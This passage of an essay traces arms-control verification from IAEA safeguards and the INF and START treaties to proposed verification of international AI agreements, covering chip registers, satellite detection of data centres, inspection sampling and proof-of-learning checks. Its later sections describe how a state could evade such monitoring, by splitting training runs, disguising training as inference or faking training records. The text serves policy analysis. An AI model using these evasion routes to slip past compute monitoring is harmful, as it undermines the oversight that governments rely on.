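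Iraq exploited that gap. It worked in secret, partly in buildings next to facilities that inspectors visited, and came close to building a weapon. The outside world found out only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then reread its existing agreements and began to exercise rights it had never used. It demanded the designs of new plants earlier and took environmental samples, which can show traces of undeclared nuclear work. For wider powers it needed a new agreement, the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts it must also report activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment centrifuges. Inspectors can visit those places at 24 hours' notice and, with some exceptions, take samples anywhere else in the country.

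The agency could use its existing rights at once, but each state had to ratify the protocol separately, which took years, and many never did. This supports a narrow version of the causal claim, that an early agreement helps by giving inspectors legal powers they can use later. Some testimony also supports a broader version. Baker cites a history of the safeguards talks in which negotiators doubted that states would accept anything more ambitious until they had more experience. According to the IAEA's own history, governments would at first have regarded short-notice inspections as an inadmissible breach of sovereignty.

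The agency needed more than experience before it used its powers, however. It had the right to take samples but did not use it for about twenty years, until the embarrassment over Iraq's secret nuclear program. The weak early system also did some harm, since Iran, Libya and Syria, like Iraq, built secret facilities while it was in force. Its designers had assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report any secret plant, that most countries could not master the whole process of making nuclear fuel, and that governments would never accept wide-ranging access. These assumptions made a limited system look good enough, and some of them later proved false.

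Baker's finding that every strong system followed a weaker one is also only limited evidence that the weaker systems led to the stronger ones. If verification improves at all, the best version will come after a worse one, whatever caused the improvement. The history of test bans shows how a sequence can stall. Governments have built most of a worldwide network of 300 sensor stations for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and it detected all six of North Korea's known tests. But the treaty has never entered into force, so nobody can use its right to on-site inspection.

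### Leaders, weapons and instruments

One rival explanation is that new leaders in Moscow changed their minds. Two cases support it. Krass's chapter for SIPRI dates the first marked softening of the Soviet position to the change of leadership after Stalin's death in 1953. Two years later, the Soviet Union offered control posts at ports and railway junctions. Gorbachev offered inspections ten months after he took office.

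Moscow had also become more open to disclosure and inspection under Brezhnev and his successors, though. When Vladimir Semyonov, the Soviet delegate at SALT II, handed over the missile figures, he told his American counterpart that he had "just repealed four hundred years of Russian history". In 1980 the Soviet Union agreed in the test-ban talks that a party could ask for an on-site inspection, and that the other could refuse if it gave reasons. In February 1984 it accepted permanent foreign monitoring of the destruction of chemical weapons.

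These look like the small steps that the step-by-step model predicts, but the chemical weapons offer stayed within the limit Zorin had set in 1961, and a host that can refuse an inspection has committed to little. Moscow went beyond both limits only in 1986.

A second explanation is that satellites could count the silos and submarines limited by SALT, but not the truck-mounted missiles and individual warheads that later treaties covered. This explains well why those treaties included inspection and SALT did not. It does not explain the timing, since the SS-20 was just as mobile in 1983, when the Soviet delegation walked out, as in 1987.

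In 1961 Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, argued that inspection must increase as arsenals shrink, because ten hidden weapons matter much more against a legal total of 50 than against 5,000. His argument fits the INF Treaty and START I, the first agreements to require deep cuts. Krass objected in 1985 that arsenals had grown since Wiesner wrote, yet Americans were demanding more verification. Krass thought Wiesner had wrongly assumed that distrust would stay constant while weapons disappeared. New START also counts against Wiesner's argument, since it cut the limit on deployed warheads from 6,000 to 1,550 but allowed fewer inspections.

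Better technology is the weakest of the three explanations for why inspection deepened in the 1980s. Satellites and seismometers made agreements possible in 1963 and 1972 by replacing inspectors, and by the mid-1970s the American arms control agency described on-site inspection as mainly a supplement to remote observation. If technology had been driving events, inspection would probably have become rarer. CORRTEX was an exception because it worked only at the test site.

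### How much access is too much

None of these explanations says why a government would refuse an inspection that could save it the cost of an arms race. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a mathematical model of the problem, in which one state may arm in secret and another monitors it. They found that a deal has to meet two conditions:

- **Transparency.** The monitoring state must have a good enough chance of detecting cheating to make cheating unattractive.
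- **Security.** What the monitors learn must not give their own side so large a military advantage that it would rather attack or build up its forces than keep the deal.

Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future gains, the transparency condition is:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

λ is the chance that a secret arms programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is the two sides' combined gain from a deal, which is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapon than after being caught, and k is the cost of the programme. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, because the deal ends either when the weapon appears or when monitors catch the attempt. The right side is the expected profit.

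With invented figures of 10 per cent for λ, 10 for S, 60 for G and 1 for k, the right side is 5 and the left side is 1 + 9τ, so monitors need at least a 44 per cent chance of detection in each period. If satellites can provide that, the two countries don't need inspectors. If the programme moves faster and λ rises to 15 per cent, the required chance rises to about 76 per cent, and satellites may no longer be enough.

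The security condition, by contrast, sets a ceiling on access. If monitors need a 76 per cent chance of detection, but the host's military secrets are safe only up to the level of access that gives a 60 per cent chance, the two sides cannot reach a deal. Without the ceiling, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the host could keep granting more access until the other side was satisfied.

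How hard it is to meet both conditions depends on the weapon and on what else inspectors would see. Weapons that are small, quick to make or hard to tell from civilian goods need closer inspection. Inspection is riskier for the host if the weapons are kept near other secrets, as on a military base. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material, which is done in a few large plants, with a ban on turning that material into weapons, which could be done quickly at any one of many military sites. The second ban would need far more intrusive checks.

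Coe and Vaynman find the same difficulty between the world wars, when France wanted inspectors to make sure that Germany stayed militarily weaker, while Britain feared that inspectors would discover its own weaknesses. The great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. Iraq's behaviour after 1991 is a more troubling case. Coe and Vaynman argue that it blocked the most intrusive inspections because it expected Washington to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Its weapons programmes had stopped by 1996, but other governments wrongly took its refusals as evidence that it was hiding weapons.

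American officials had the same worry about their own sites. A senator suggested that the United States might not want communists running around its defence plants. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, replied that Lockheed probably would not like Soviet colonels walking through its secret aircraft works. In February 1988, two months after signing the INF Treaty, the United States was preparing its position on long-range missiles. Shultz told a planning meeting that the country would have to weigh how intrusive it wanted inspections to be against its own security.

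Coe and Vaynman compare two rounds of talks on intermediate-range missiles and conclude that a deal became possible when the conflict between the two conditions went from severe to mild. The ban helps explain this change, because inspectors would visit listed sites where the banned missiles were about to disappear, leaving few missile secrets to protect there. In the model, a limit of zero can also make verification harder, because a few hidden weapons matter more when nobody else has any. That effect was small in 1987 because both countries kept thousands of other nuclear warheads.

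### What set the date

The trade-off between transparency and security explains why inspection is hard to accept. The ban that eased this trade-off came in July 1987, but Moscow had already accepted inspection in Europe in September 1986 and, in principle, for missiles at Reykjavik that October. Something other than the ban must have led to those earlier decisions.

Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that a government 90 per cent sure its rival will cheat does not bother to negotiate. When a new leader or a political crisis makes it less sure, with the odds closer to even, a deal becomes worth the risk even without trust, but only with heavy monitoring in case the rival does cheat. In September 1987 Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. In Moscow, memos of late 1986 had noted Reagan's falling popularity, the scandal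 over secret American arms sales to Iran, and his party's losses in the congressional elections. Vaynman thinks these doubts on both sides probably helped to produce the INF Treaty.

This is the only explanation that predicts both the speed of the change and how intrusive the checks were. The step-by-step model predicts a gradual extension of existing measures, but Gorbachev accepted inspection of missiles before any inspector had visited a Soviet exercise under the Stockholm agreement.

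Political change does not always create an opening. Three Soviet leaders died between November 1982 and March 1985, and the missile talks collapsed during that period. After Stalin's death, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, was so certain of Soviet hostility that his public attitude did not vary with Soviet behaviour, according to a study cited in the SIPRI book. Uncertainty creates an opening only if the government on the other side is willing to notice it. Gorbachev also went beyond creating doubt by overruling officers who objected to inspectors.

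The evidence supports only a weaker form of the causal claim. Earlier agreements made later ones quicker to draft and easier to carry out, as the IAEA's unused rights and START I's reuse of the INF system show, but they did not determine when a government would open its bases to inspectors.

### Scoring 31 agreements

A wider comparison points the same way. In *Trust but Quantify*, Miars, Riley and colleagues scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification, to see whether governments build stronger checks for more dangerous weapons. The study was a quick exercise that came out of a two-day research event at Uppsala University in April 2026.

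The score combines six variables. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access each have a weight of 2.0. Two more, weighted 1.5 each, measure whether inspections start automatically or the host can delay or refuse them, and how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover. The independence of the inspectors and the provisions for remote observation have lower weights. The weights are a matter of judgement, and readers can adjust them in an online tool to see how the rankings change.

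| Agreement | Score | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 | Expired in 2009 |
| New START | 56.84 | Expired in February 2026 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 | United States withdrew in 2019 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.82 | United States withdrew in 2018 |
| Open Skies Treaty of 1992 (observation flights) | 36.47 | United States and Russia have left |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 | In force |
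| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 | In force |
| Seabed Treaty (no nuclear weapons on the ocean floor) | 13.82 | In force |

On average, agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points more than those on low-risk ones, so danger does matter. But there were many exceptions. The treaty on biological weapons has almost no verification, though the weapons are extremely dangerous, while Open Skies scored above the average for high-risk agreements. Miars and colleagues attribute the exceptions to the political conditions of each negotiation. They explain the high scores of the US–Soviet treaties by symmetry, since both sides had the same reasons and ability to demand checks.

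The conclusion is plausible, but the score does not measure political conditions, so "politics" is only a label for whatever danger does not explain. The Iran deal also fits poorly with symmetry, because inspectors checked only Iran. The score depends more on the kinds of measures in an agreement than on how often they were used, so New START comes within two points of START I despite having no factory monitoring and fewer visits.

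The last column of the table is not from the study. The four agreements with the most intensive verification have all collapsed or expired, while the three with the least are still in force. Weak verification is not why those three lasted. States rarely want to put weapons on the seabed, so the treaty against it barely constrains them, whereas limits on missiles bind them every day. But intensive verification clearly did not keep states from abandoning an agreement.

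### How inspection ended

The decline in inspection began with choices that looked sensible at the time. START I ran for 15 years and expired on 5 December 2009. American monitors left Votkinsk, and for 14 months neither country had the right to inspect the other's long-range missiles. New START, which took effect in February 2011, did not bring the monitors back. Baker reports that this was partly because watching the gate was expensive and of limited use. The treaty also cut the quota from as many as 28 inspections a year to 18 and merged START I's many types of inspection into two more extensive ones.

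Ifft attributes the reduced checks on the destruction of weapons to the greater trust that came with START I and the end of the Cold War, and to the closure of many bases. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, also recalled that the armed forces had complained about the cost and disruption of inspections. But habit sometimes kept old measures in place. New START retained the exchange of missile test data because several senators regarded it as central to START I's success, although inspectors now counted warheads directly and no longer needed the data. Under the step-by-step model, trust should lead governments to accept more intrusion, but here it persuaded them that they could manage with less.

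The INF Treaty's inspection rights ended in 2001, as the text provided, and the treaty later broke down over a missile. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of secretly developing and testing a ground-launched missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied the accusation, and the United States withdrew in August 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, was free to build such missiles. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring, mainly by remote observation, had worked well enough, though it is unclear how long the missile programme had been running before anyone noticed.

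Sceptics of arms control, such as the American think tank the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), argue that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The five years between the accusation and the withdrawal give this some support. They also show a limit of verification. In 2014 Ifft called the response to violations probably the weakest part of the whole system. Better inspections would have produced more evidence, but Washington would still have had to decide how to respond to it.

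New START's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The two governments extended the treaty for five years in 2021 without restarting inspections. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia said it would not admit American inspectors. In February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty but promised to stay within the limits. Vladimir Putin complained that Ukraine had attacked Russian long-range bomber bases with Western help, and that Americans now wanted to inspect such bases.

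The complaint may have been a pretext, but it also illustrates Coe and Vaynman's security condition. An inspection that had been safe in 2015 looked unsafe to Moscow once it believed that what inspectors saw could help someone bomb the base, even though neither the missiles nor the inspection procedures had changed. The United States responded in 2023 by withholding its own data and notifications.

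In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if Washington did the same, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no agreement to replace it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists Open Skies and the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty, a 1990 agreement on tanks, artillery and aircraft, among the agreements the parties had already abandoned. By April 2026 Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, saw no successor to New START in sight, and Kommersant's report that August of no treaty and no talks suggests that nothing had changed. The oldest measures, the 1963 hotline and the 1971 accident notices, remain. They have no expiry date and do not depend on any list of weapons.

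Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that it makes little sense to work on enforceable checks until both sides are seriously open to a deal. That may be too strong, because the scientists who tested detectors in the 1980s did useful work before governments were ready. But it does describe the present obstacle. Satellites have kept improving, trucks still hide missiles as well as they did in 1987, and the two countries now have decades of inspection experience. Of the causes proposed for the growth of inspection, only the improvement in political relations has reversed. Krass wrote in 1985 that détente can become confrontation almost overnight, whereas a technical problem stays solved.

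### Whether trust should have prevented it

Inspection did not build enough trust to make the US–Russian relationship hard to break, despite more than 850 inspections under the INF Treaty and more than 1,100 under START I. By Ifft's count, states had also carried out more than 5,000 inspections under the conventional forces treaty by 2014, and over 1,000 observation flights under Open Skies. Russia and the United States stopped participating in both of those treaties.

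Krass's SIPRI chapter had given reasons to doubt that inspection works this way. Evidence can prove a violation but never complete compliance, so a suspicious government can always believe that cheating is happening somewhere else. He described an experiment in which students supervised two workers but could watch only one closely. Both workers produced the same amount, but when asked afterwards which one needed closer watching, nearly all the students chose the one they had been watching, apparently because that worker might have behaved well only under supervision. Krass concluded that evidence of compliance builds confidence only where governments are already inclined to be reassured.

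But in other experiments he cited, people who had cooperated before were readier to trust each other when they later competed. Both findings can be true if what people learn depends on why they think the other side behaved well. Russian and American inspectors may well have come to trust each other personally, as the laboratory scientists of 1988 did, but we can infer little from that about how their presidents would behave in a war.

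The confidence that inspections produced was also narrow. The State Department certified in its 2013 report that Russia was complying with New START, so the system was working. But it checked the numbers of missiles and warheads, and an accurate count could not be expected to settle the disputes that ended the treaties, which were over a different missile, China and Ukraine.

Tefera and colleagues draw a gloomier conclusion from 128 arms control treaties signed between 1817 and 2021. They count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, and infer that verification needs mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. The timing fits a political explanation, but the INF Treaty is a poor example of trust. American officials were still arguing about Soviet intentions three months before the signing, and much of the treaty existed because they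 remained unsure. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, which looks beyond the US–Russian case, also finds that adversaries can reach agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones.

The best evidence that inspection could withstand a crisis comes from 2014. Russia annexed Crimea that March, and relations with Washington became worse than at any time since the 1980s, but the two countries went on inspecting each other's missile bases for six more years, until the pandemic stopped the visits. Habit, or the visits' usefulness to both militaries, kept them going. It is impossible to know whether they would have continued after February 2022 without the pandemic, but Russia would at least have had to expel inspectors who were already coming, which is more conspicuous than declining to let them back in.

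## 2021 to 2025: the same steps worked out for chips and data centres

The first method for checking how someone had trained an AI model came out of work on ownership disputes. In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed "proof of learning", in which a developer keeps a record of the training run and a checker repeats parts of it to see whether they lead to the model. Shavit (2023) applied the idea to arms control in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) If a government can account for everything its chips have done, it can show that they did not train a forbidden model.

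Shavit's scheme has three parts. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the chip's memory. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can stockpile them secretly. Inspectors then examine a random sample of chips and ask the developer for the transcript that explains each snapshot.

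Several of these steps were still unsolved, and three longer studies took them up. Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, surveyed the possible mechanisms in November 2024. Baker and four colleagues, three of them at the RAND research organisation, published *Verifying International Agreements on AI* in July 2025. Harack, Trager and colleagues published a University of Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, the same month. All three studies assume that the inspected party is a capable state that will cheat if it thinks it can get away with it.

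Scher and Thiergart rated each mechanism for feasibility and development time. Their times cover design and installation, and assume political commitment on the scale of the US response to the 11 September 2001 attacks. They rated the feasibility of every mechanism in this table "high", meaning they knew of no major technical obstacle.

| Measure in the missile treaties | Version for AI | Time needed |
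|---|---|---|
| Remote observation | Satellite images of data centres, chip factories and power supplies | Under 1 year |
| Data exchange | Register of chips, with owners and locations | Under 1 year |
| On-site inspection | Counting chips and checking their serial numbers | Under 1 year |
| Continuous monitoring | Joint watch on the fences and gates of data centres | Under 2 years |
| Continuous monitoring | Chips that show signs of tampering | 1–5 years |
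| Continuous monitoring | Chips that prove roughly where they are | 2–4 years |

These mechanisms show where the chips are. The other side needs further mechanisms to find out what the chips are computing, and Scher and Thiergart thought most of those required years of research.

### What a satellite would see

The time a training run takes is the number of operations it needs divided by the product of the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the share of that speed the run uses. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If a run uses 40 per cent of that, 100,000 chips do 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second and complete 10<sup>26</sup> in about 29 days. Assuming 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including servers, networking and cooling, the site draws 150 megawatts.

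The last column gives the time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the limit above which the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would ban training. The last row shows the largest number of chips the treaty would let anyone keep outside monitored facilities.

| Chips | Power | Time for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Time for 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 MW | 29 days | 7 hours |
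| 10,000 | 15 MW | 290 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 8 years | 29 days |
| 16 | 24 kW | 500 years | 5 years |

A 150-megawatt site is hard to hide. It needs a large grid connection or its own generators. Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, so the site also needs cooling equipment that a satellite can photograph. Construction takes much longer than 29 days, so a rival would probably know about the building before the first run started. But the photographs would not show what the chips were doing. The owner could serve customers for a year, train a forbidden model for a month and then return to serving customers, and the building would look the same throughout. Harack and colleagues conclude that satellites can show the rough scale of a data centre but not whether its computations follow any rule.

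A 15-megawatt site draws about as much power as many factories. Scher and Thiergart warn that satellite images may not distinguish a data centre from other industrial buildings, or an AI data centre from an ordinary one. They think a search for hidden sites might work above about 50,000 chips, or 75 megawatts on the same assumptions. A cheater with 10,000 chips would therefore have a good chance of escaping satellite detection, but would have to stay hidden for 290 days instead of 29. The slower run would use the same total energy as the faster one, about 100 gigawatt-hours.

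A developer could avoid that choice by splitting the run. Ten sites of 10,000 chips, linked over long distances, would also finish in about 29 days if splitting the work caused no slowdown, and none would draw more than 15 megawatts. Training across several sites used to be inefficient, but both studies treat it as a practical option for a state that wants to cheat.

Remote observation of AI is therefore weaker than it was for missile silos, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts satellite images only as a supplement to its six main layers of verification. Two of those layers, interviews and whistleblower programmes, rely on people who know about the project, and a third relies on intelligence agencies. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective. Harack and colleagues doubt that they would be for high-stakes projects, because a government can staff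 a secret programme with loyal people and keep inspectors away from anyone who has seen a violation. An intelligence agency that finds a hidden site may also be unwilling to reveal how it did so, a problem the United States had already faced over Soviet telemetry.

### Declared chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips themselves instead of searching for data centres. In 2024 fewer than 20 factories made the most advanced chips, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Shavit's plan starts at those factories. Each silicon wafer would pass through a documented chain of custody until a finished chip reached its owner, and the last holder would be responsible for anything that went missing on the way. A directory would link the chip's permanent serial number to its owner, who would have to report resales and breakages. START I's identifiers for mobile missiles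 worked in a similar way.

The register would be weakest for chips already in use. By 2023 manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features that Shavit's scheme needs, and governments may not be able to find them all. By 2024 there were millions, with no central record. Shavit accepts that no one could detect a run small enough to be done on unregistered chips. The owner of 10,000 unregistered old chips could reach the draft treaty's ceiling in three days.

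The owner would also have to say where the chips are, as START I required for missiles. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces to resist this if they come to see chips as part of their military power, and suggest research into data centres built inside shipping containers. Inspectors could examine and seal these containers before the owner moved them to an undisclosed place. Instruments inside would still show what the chips were doing without revealing where they were.

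A second declaration would cover what the chips have done, so that the other side could check whether enough computing time was left over for a forbidden run. At 40 per cent use, a site with 100,000 chips performs about 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations a year. To rule out a hidden run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the owner has to account for at least 92 per cent of the year's work. For a run of 10<sup>24</sup>, the figure is more than 99.9 per cent. A low limit on the size of a run is much harder to check, because a small error in the accounts could hide a forbidden run.

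### Notice of runs and incidents

Shavit suggests that developers could have to report large training runs, either to inform their own regulators or to reassure competitors. As with notice of a missile launch, the other side would know in advance what it was about to see, in this case a data centre working at full power for a month. Because a developer could choose not to report a run, the value of these reports depends on the register and on inspections.

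Unlike a launch notice, a notice of training could also commit the developer to its data and settings in advance. Before starting, the developer would put them through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. Anyone can later confirm that a file matches its string, but nobody can work back from the string to the file. The chips would record the string before training began. The developer would not yet know when the chips would take their snapshots or what the snapshots would contain, so it could not prepare a false training history that led to them. Shavit points out that this doesn't work well for reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its own training data during training and nobody can commit to that data in advance.

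Some researchers would replace notice with consent. Under these proposals, several governments would each hold part of a cryptographic key, and a large run could not start until enough of them had signed. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), nobody has built a prototype. Designers would have to decide, among other things, what happens if a government does not respond.

A government can report an AI incident without first listing its chips. Like the 1971 duty to report nuclear accidents, this works only when the government wants the other side to know. Harack and colleagues say that parties cannot yet verify an agreement to detect and respond to AI emergencies, but might be able to after five years of serious effort.

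### How many chips an inspector has to check

An inspector can confirm a declared number of chips by counting them and reading serial numbers, much as START inspectors did for missiles. But an extra missile was itself a violation, whereas a count can't show whether 10,000 legal chips have been used illegally. In Shavit's scheme the inspector therefore also reads the snapshot records and checks the chips for physical tampering.

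Inspectors can check a sample of chips, because a large training run has to use many chips and one is enough to expose it. Shavit calculated how many they would have to sample each year, out of a stock of 10 million, for a 90 per cent chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. The calculation extends the one for random visits to missile sites by including how often a chip saves a snapshot, which Shavit set at once every ten days on average.

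| Size of run | Model of that size | Chips to inspect a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 2,430,000 |
| 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | PaLM (Google, 2022) | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Shavit's projection | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Shavit's projection | 6,020 |

A lower limit requires more checks. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could police runs of 10<sup>25</sup> worldwide if the chips were three times as fast as the H100. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. By the table's scaling, the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> would require about 760,000 checks a year, even with the slower chips. That is possible but would take an agency several times as large.

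The table also assumes that catching a run a month after it has finished is soon enough. To stop a run in progress, inspectors would have to detect it when less of its work was done, and catching it a quarter of the way through would take about four times as many checks. A government could also ask several firms to contribute a few chips each, so that no firm's share stood out. Shavit proposes sampling from all the world's chips as a single stock, which makes sense only for the largest runs because of the numbers involved.

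Harack and colleagues are optimistic that visits to data centres would reveal little sensitive information. Using only their own senses, inspectors would see the layout, machines and cables they came to check, but could not see a model's contents by looking at the chip that holds them. This would make Coe and Vaynman's security condition easier to meet than at a missile base, provided that governments keep AI hardware away from military sites. If an owner still objects to visitors, Shavit proposes removing the storage drives and taking the chosen servers to a neutral building.

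Shavit also suggested that companies start practising with non-profits and government bodies to learn what inspections cost, much as the Wyoming agreement allowed trial inspections for START. Harack and colleagues warn that inspectors could not repeatedly examine millions of chips in detail, so they propose using visits to check a site when it joins the system, look at equipment after repairs, and make random or challenge inspections.

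### Instruments that stay

Monitors at a data centre's gates, like those at Votkinsk, could check whether chips enter or leave. Cameras inside could show whether anyone moves or rewires them. Neither method could show whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions (inference).

One of the measures Scher and Thiergart prefer is restricting the cables between chips. Training on many chips requires them to exchange large amounts of data continually, while answering a user in text requires very little. Engineers could group the chips into pods of perhaps 128, with fast links inside each pod and slow ones to everything outside. Inspectors and cameras would confirm that nobody had added faster cables, without seeing any code. With the chips in the example, one pod would need about 62 years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations but only about seven and a half months to reach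 10<sup>24</sup>, so pods of that size would not enforce the draft treaty's ceiling. Slow links could also hamper lawful services that send images or video, and new training methods might need less communication between chips.

Power use is another clue. Scher and Thiergart think a determined state could disguise training as inference, for example by running it 20 per cent slower and accepting the delay. Inspectors would do better if they could read the code once while measuring the power it draws, then compare later measurements with that baseline. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) covers the general approach of recognising a computation from its physical traces. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electric current that chips draw, and refers to recordings from Nvidia H200 chips in which someone hid training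 inside sessions declared as serving users. That is the right test, because a cheat would do the same. But success with one type of chip would be only a start, since there are many kinds of AI chips and they change every year.

A network tap, a device on the cables that records what passes between the chips or a fingerprint of it, could be more informative because the record can be compared with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for one, called a Secure Gateway Device, to show that a cluster ran nothing undeclared. The paper does not address whether the declared work was legal. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install devices of this kind, outside the AI chips, after as little as several months of concentrated effort, though the cost and difficulty at scale are unknown. Elsewhere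 they say serious work has to begin at least a year, and perhaps several, before full verification.

Security features in the chips could give the closest view. They would take the longest to introduce, because designers would have to change some of the most complex objects anyone makes, and new chips would take more than a year to become a large share of those in use. For instance, a chip could show roughly where it is by answering signals from several servers. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server gets an answer within 10 milliseconds of sending its signal, the answer must come from no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret key, but if someone extracted the key, a machine elsewhere could answer in its place.

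Scher and Thiergart suggest a compromise: a small, secure processor sealed with the AI chip in a box that would destroy the chip if anyone broke in. They estimate that developing it would take one to two years, and that producing it and fitting it to existing chips would take another year. Fitting it requires physical access to the chips, so it cannot cover the ones nobody can find. Each government would also need to be sure that the other had not built in a hidden weakness.

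### Checking the record without seeing the model

A training transcript shows what a developer did, but it also contains the data, the methods and the finished model, which a company or army would be least willing to hand over. Scher and Thiergart compare the likely sensitivity of this material with that of nuclear weapon locations. Shavit and the Oxford report propose similar ways around this problem.

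During training, the chips or network taps would produce hashes of the data they handled, and the other side would receive only the hashes. The developer would keep the originals. When the time came to check, the developer would take them to a small computing cluster that both governments had inspected and cut off from outside networks. The cluster would first confirm that the files matched the hashes. It would then repeat short stretches of training, starting each from a saved version of the model, using the recorded data and comparing the result with the next saved version. Because chips introduce tiny random differences, the two need only be close:

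‖W′ − W‖ < ε

W is the saved version, W′ is the repeated one, and ε is the largest difference that noise could explain. If enough stretches passed, the cluster would run the other side's tests, which might check whether the total compute was below the limit or whether the model could carry out a cyberattack. It would output only whether the developer had passed, and nobody would see the model or the data. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that tools like these would allow credible governance of AI without exposing state or company secrets. They resemble the "information barrier" for warheads, but they would have to process whole models and large amounts of data.

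The repeated training is the weakest part of the scheme. Other researchers found ways to fake records that passed the original 2021 test. A government has more resources than an ordinary forger, since it has the true record to work from and may be willing to spend more on the fake than on the training. Shavit found no method with proven security. It helps the checker that the developer has to submit the record before knowing which tests will be run on it. The IAEA keeps some of its detection methods secret for the same reason.

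Both sides also have to trust the cluster's chips, but a finished advanced chip cannot be examined completely without destroying it. The tests need checking too, since a program presented as a compliance test could be written to leak the model. Harack and colleagues suggest that the two sides inspect each other's code and tests inside the protected system, and that researchers develop public methods for judging whether a secret test measures what its owner claims. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares the protection that cloud companies already sell with the protection needed against a state with physical possession of the chips, and finds a substantial but narrowing gap.

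Harack and colleagues note that Vaynman and Tristan Volpe judged verification of AI politically infeasible in 2023 without examining tools that protect privacy. Such tools are meant to allow more checking without giving away more secrets. If they fail, Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism looks reasonable, because checks close enough to detect a forbidden run would reveal too much. Harack and colleagues rate rules on computing in data centres as unverifiable today, but expect that a few years of serious effort could make them verifiable.

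### Where chips and models differ from missiles

A missile has one purpose, but the chips that train a dangerous model can also train a medical one or forecast the weather. Shavit observes that the difference may lie only in the code and the data. Because nobody has a reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, Shavit would at first let owners exempt some chips, so the system could verify only the rest. Uranium enrichment is a closer precedent than missiles, since the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. The IAEA has to check that a legal industry is not supplying an illegal one, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) considers each of the agency's methods for use on AI.

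Chips are also easier to move than SS-20 missiles. Scher and Thiergart warn that lost or stolen chips would be hard to find because they look like ordinary computers from a distance and have no notable physical signature. Nuclear warheads, by contrast, emit radiation. The proposed remedy is to gather chips in a few monitored buildings. Their owners could still use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

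A trained model is a file, so a government could delete it in front of inspectors and keep a copy, which might run on ordinary gaming hardware. The missile treaties had no equivalent problem, because an SS-20 was gone once Soviet crews had destroyed it. Shavit's system could catch someone training an illegal model but could do nothing about copies afterwards. Late detection is therefore a bigger problem than it was under the INF Treaty, where inspectors who found a hidden missile could have it destroyed. For this reason, researchers concentrate on stopping the training in time and on security that keeps model files from leaving the data centre.

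A model's abilities also have to be tested, whereas warheads can be counted. Training compute is a useful stand-in, but Shavit acknowledged that nobody could reliably predict from it what a model would be able to do. Scher and Thiergart describe the science of testing models as still at an early stage. Two governments could therefore agree on a test result and still disagree about whether the model was dangerous. The SALT II dispute over throw-weight was narrower, because both sides at least agreed on what they were trying to measure.

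Training compute also becomes a less reliable stand-in for ability over time, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the same ability. If they cut it by a factor of eight, a model that once took 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and the example's 10,000-chip site would finish it in 36 days instead of 290. Developers can also improve a finished model with further training, or get better answers by giving it more computing time on each question, and a limit on the initial training run covers neither. Governments could lower the limit as algorithms improve, but each reduction adds inspections and reduces the amount of unexplained computing they can tolerate. Missile treaties did not have to deal with warheads that became easier to build every year.

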